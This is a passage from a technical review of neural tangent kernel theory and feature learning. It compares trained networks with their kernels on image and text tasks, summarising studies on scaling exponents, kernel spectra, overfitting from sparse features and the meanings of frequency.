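Photographs resemble the favourable case because most of their variation, and most of the information about their labels, is at low spatial frequencies. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this account on the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST, which are small pictures of clothing. On the original pictures, a network with one hidden layer and its NTK were about equally accurate. When they added noise to the high spatial frequencies of the training and test images, the kernel's accuracy fell much faster than the network's. The same happened when they replaced the low frequencies with noise of matching mean and covariance, which left only high-frequency information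 about the label. A small convolutional network and its kernel gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10. These tests are good evidence because they change the structure of the data while keeping the methods the same.

### Finding a direction in one step

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) shows how training can find a hidden direction. In the limit where the numbers of samples, input dimensions and hidden units grow in proportion, a wide range of fixed kernels, including the NTK, cannot beat the best linear function of the input.

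Their target depends on one unknown direction $\beta$. In the first gradient step, the weight vectors of the hidden units all move almost exactly along the same line, given by

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i .$$

If the target has a linear part, this average points towards $\beta$, apart from sampling noise. Ba and colleagues then fit the output weights on fresh data. After a small first step, the network does better than it did with its initial random features but cannot outperform the best linear function. After a step larger by a factor of the square root of the width, it can outperform the best linear function for some targets.

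The argument does not cover the target $x_1^2-1$, which has no linear part. The average of $y\,x$ is then zero, so it provides no signal for the first step. How quickly a network overcomes the limits of its kernel therefore depends on the target as well as the learning rate.

### Networks and their kernels on photographs

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured when a network learns a useful kernel. They trained ResNet20, a small convolutional network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. At various points they replaced the network with its linear approximation and continued training, which froze the kernel from then on.

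Freezing the kernel after three or four passes through the data, instead of at the start, cut the test error by at least two thirds. Freezing it after 30 to 90 passes gave about the same error as the full 200 passes of ordinary training. The experiment somewhat overstates how good the frozen kernel is, because the linear approximation starts with what the network has already learned, so it is accurate if the network is accurate when the kernel freezes.

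In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) removed this advantage by fitting each kernel from zero rather than from the network's current output. They used a convolutional architecture from 2018 to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, whose images come from a generative model. For each method, they fitted a power law $n^{-\beta}$ to the test error, where $n$ is the number of training images. The last column below follows from their exponents.

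| Method | Exponent $\beta$ | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| NTK at infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Network's own initial NTK | 0.185 | 42 times |
| NTK after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | about 840 times |
| NTK after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | about 1,270 times |

The kernel learned from 64,000 images had a lower error than the one learned from 16,000, so the last two rows do not mean that training made the kernel worse. Both kernels, however, improved slowly when Vyas and colleagues fitted them to more data. When they instead trained a network on $n$ images and fitted its final kernel to the same $n$ images, the kernel performed about as well as the network at every sample size. The network's advantage comes from learning a kernel that keeps improving as the training set grows. In a separate test, they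 fitted learned kernels to only 500 images, and accuracy kept rising as the set used to learn the kernel grew to about a million.

Vyas and colleagues chose a parametrisation in which the network and its kernel must agree at infinite width. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, well above the infinite-width kernel's 0.213. With only 4,000 training images, however, widening the network first lowered its test error and then raised it towards the kernel's. The deterioration was clearer on street-view digits with 1,000 training images, where they could test widths up to 4,096. This is strong evidence that kernel movement helped on these tasks, because the networks lost accuracy as extra width suppressed that movement.

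The learning rate had a similar effect. Tripling it raised the exponent to 0.333, and dividing it by ten lowered it to 0.262. *Is deeper better?* (2020) also found that the test error approaches that of the NTK at small learning rates. In one comparison, a network with seven hidden layers did better than a network with one at small learning rates, but the one-layer network did better when each used its best learning rate. Fixed kernels can therefore be a poor guide to which architecture will generalise better.

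The two groups describe the timing differently. Fort and colleagues report a rapid change in the first few passes through the data and a slower one afterwards. Vyas and colleagues found that the network behaved like its initial kernel for about half a pass, and that the kernel's error then fell as a power of time. Both descriptions can fit the same curve, because a power law drops steeply at first when plotted on linear axes.

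### Kernel spectra before and after training

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) examined how the kernel's eigenvalues change in networks that do and do not outperform their initial kernel. They trained the same tanh network, with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units, on 2,000 noisy samples of a target that depended mostly on one hidden direction. The table includes stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples in each step, at two learning rates.

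| Training method | Test error | Eigenvalues after training |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with the initial kernel | 0.319 | Same as at the start |
| Gradient descent | 0.364 | Overall distribution unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent, rate 0.1 | 0.369 | Overall distribution unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent, rate 22 | 0.238 | One large eigenvalue separates from the rest |
| Adam | 0.211 | Many large eigenvalues |

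Only the networks whose spectra changed performed better than the initial kernel. A separate eigenvalue appeared once the learning rate passed a threshold, and its eigenvector was aligned with the labels. The leading direction of the first layer's weights was aligned with the hidden direction of the target.

The kernel can change during training even if the overall distribution of its eigenvalues does not. Wang and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the total change in the kernel stays bounded as the network and dataset grow. This bound preserves the overall distribution, but a few eigenvalues could still move and the eigenvectors could rotate.

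A small convolutional network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 images showed a similar pattern. With gradient descent, the spectrum stayed the same and test accuracy was 79%. With stochastic gradient descent, the spectrum gained more large eigenvalues and accuracy was 84%. With Adam, the spectrum changed more and accuracy was 86.4%. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the kernel, because the optimisers also differ in other ways.

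Large eigenvalues do not guarantee good predictions either, because the corresponding eigenvectors have to match the target. In another test, training produced weights with many large singular values, but the network predicted worse than a constant equal to the average label.

### When learned features make the predictor rougher

Feature learning can also raise the test error. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) found that very wide, fully connected networks had a higher test error with feature learning than with lazy training on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

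They explain this with the task of learning the constant 1 on a circle, using a ReLU network without biases. A lazy network adds up the responses of many hidden units that point in all directions, so their individual corners average out. Feature learning with small initial weights or weight decay concentrates the units in a few directions, at most about as many as there are training points. The resulting function has a corner wherever the units in one of these directions switch on or off. It fits the training points but is less smooth between them than the lazy network's function.

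For random targets on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, with no preferred direction, Petrini and colleagues derive how fast the test error falls with the number of samples. If the target is smooth enough, the error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with

$$\beta_{\text{lazy}}=\frac{2d}{d-1},\qquad \beta_{\text{feature}}=\frac{d+2}{d-1}.$$

| Input dimension | Lazy training | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
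| 3 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 1.33 |

In five dimensions, ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 320 with lazy training and about 56 with feature learning. For rough targets, the error falls at the same rate with both methods as data increases. The derivation is not fully rigorous in higher dimensions, but experiments in two, three and five dimensions agreed with it.

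A photograph's class does not depend equally on all directions, so the sphere is only a partial model for images. Petrini and colleagues argue that the relevant smoothness is under slight deformations, such as stretching part of a picture, which rarely change its class. They measured how much each network's output changed when a deformation moved every pixel by about one position, and divided this by the change under random noise of the same size. The ratio was lower for lazy training on all three datasets. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is only correlational because they did not alter the smoothness directly.

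Whether moving the weights helps depends partly on the architecture. The tests by Fort and by Vyas used convolutional networks, and Petrini and colleagues note that modern convolutional networks become less sensitive to deformations during training. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would need many units to stay smooth under all small deformations. Concentrating the units in a few directions therefore hurts on images, but it helps when the target does not vary along most directions, as in the example with one relevant coordinate.

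### How much the kernel moves and how much it helps

In 2025 Göring and colleagues argued that the amount a network's features change is a poor indicator of how well the network generalises. They defined the benefit of feature learning as the test error of NTK regression minus that of the trained network. One of their targets was a staircase function, a sum of products in which each product adds at least one new variable, as in $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$. A network can learn such a function one variable at a time. Theirs had eight products and 30 inputs, each $\pm1$. Beyond about 1,000 samples, a network with four hidden layers of 400 units had a test error orders of magnitude below the kernel's. A polynomial of degree 5 that depended on three hidden directions gave a similar result.

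To separate how much a network changes from whether the change helps, the researchers trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. A network can't learn anything from shuffled labels that helps it predict new examples. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel moved about as far from its starting point with shuffled labels as with true ones. For the staircase function, the kernel moved further with true labels once there were about 3,000 samples. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference but barely changed the test error.

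The kernel must still have adapted in that last result, because a fixed kernel would have given the much higher error of NTK regression. But how far the kernel moved was no longer a guide to whether the changes were useful.

Measures based on the last hidden layer had the same weakness. With 2,000 units per layer and 20,000 samples, the test loss was $2\times10^{-7}$ for true labels and 6.4 for shuffled ones, yet most measures of feature change did not clearly separate the two cases. One measure, the share of the true target that lay in the leading eigenfunctions of the last layer's kernel, did follow the test error. Computing it requires knowing the target, so it is more useful for explaining generalisation than for predicting it.

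Göring and colleagues show that the amount of feature learning is a poor measure of its benefit. This does not mean that feature learning is unimportant, since some of the largest gaps between networks and kernels occur on their own artificial targets.

The initial kernel can indicate where a large benefit is possible. Little of the staircase function lay in the leading eigenfunctions of the initial kernel. Much more of the CIFAR-10 target did, which helps explain why the kernel kept pace with the network up to a larger sample size on CIFAR-10. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found that alignment between the target and the initial kernel also ranks tasks by how hard they are for fully trained deep networks. A fixed kernel can therefore help predict which tasks are harder for a network, even when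 it badly underestimates the network's accuracy.

### Two meanings of frequency for images

For image classifiers, "frequency" can refer to the picture or to the function the network computes. Image frequency is how fast brightness changes across the pixels of one picture, while function frequency is how fast the network's output changes as the whole picture changes.

Image frequency and function frequency are independent. A fine checkerboard pattern $v$ has the highest possible image frequency, but the function $v\cdot x$, which measures how strongly picture $x$ contains the pattern, is linear and therefore as smooth as a non-constant function can be. A rapid sine wave in the picture's average brightness has a high function frequency but depends only on the lowest image frequency. Spectral bias concerns function frequency, but Ghorbani and colleagues changed image frequencies in their tests.

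Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured the frequency of the functions learned by convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they varied the certainty of the training labels as a sine wave of the image vector's length. The networks fitted slow waves almost immediately but did not fit the fastest ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily.

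In a second experiment they gradually blended one test image into another and measured what share of the variation in the predicted class probabilities was at high frequencies. During training this share fell between images of the same class and rose between images of different classes. The gap was larger with more accurate architectures, more training data and better data augmentation.

A good classifier in these tests is therefore smooth within each class and changes sharply between classes, so a low-pass filter with one cutoff for the whole input space describes it poorly. Some of the sharpness may only reflect confidence, because scaling up a network's raw outputs makes the predicted probabilities switch more abruptly without moving the boundary between classes. Blends of two photographs are also unlike real photographs, so a network's behaviour on them may not matter much for its accuracy.

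Results for ten ImageNet models, all from 2021 or earlier, were less uniform. The gap between the two kinds of path again widened during training, but in CoAtNets, which combine convolutions with transformer attention layers, the share of high frequencies within a class sometimes rose too. ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, had more high-frequency variation in classes with more varied images.

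Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also tested both meanings of frequency by adding waves to the labels that varied along particular image patterns. For the same function frequency, a wave was easier to learn along a pattern with low image frequency. Photographs vary most in those directions, which would explain the result, although the convolutional architecture could also contribute.

### From coordinate networks to images and text

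Much of what makes coordinate networks predictable does not apply to classifiers. Samples on a grid have a Nyquist frequency, which can guide the choice of $\omega$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so even a grid with two levels per value would need about $10^{925}$ images. No dataset comes close, so there is no sampling rate from which to set a single bandwidth. A coordinate network also has to reproduce fine detail, while a classifier should ignore most changes to a picture.

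The relation between eigenvalues and learning carries over to images, where degree and variance replace frequency, as in the 2025 formula by Karkada and colleagues.

Frequency is even less clearly defined for text, because there is no natural point halfway between two words. One option is to measure how fast the output changes along a line between the model's vectors for two words. Another is to use degree, as for inputs of $\pm1$. A function has low degree if it depends on words separately or in small groups, and high degree if it depends on many words jointly. The two can disagree, and neither measures how often a word occurs.

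Researchers can avoid the problem by studying the kernel's eigenvectors directly. The 2026 measurements of spectral position in small language models used this approach, but did not include a comparison of the models' accuracy with that of regression using their initial kernels. Wang, Engel and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer from 2018, to classify the sentiment of tweets. They tracked the conjugate kernel, which is related to the NTK, because the full NTK would have been too large to compute. The conjugate kernel's leading eigenvector became more aligned with the labels during training, and the model reached 84% accuracy on new tweets. Without a run in which the kernel stayed fixed, we cannot tell how much of that accuracy came from the change in the kernel.
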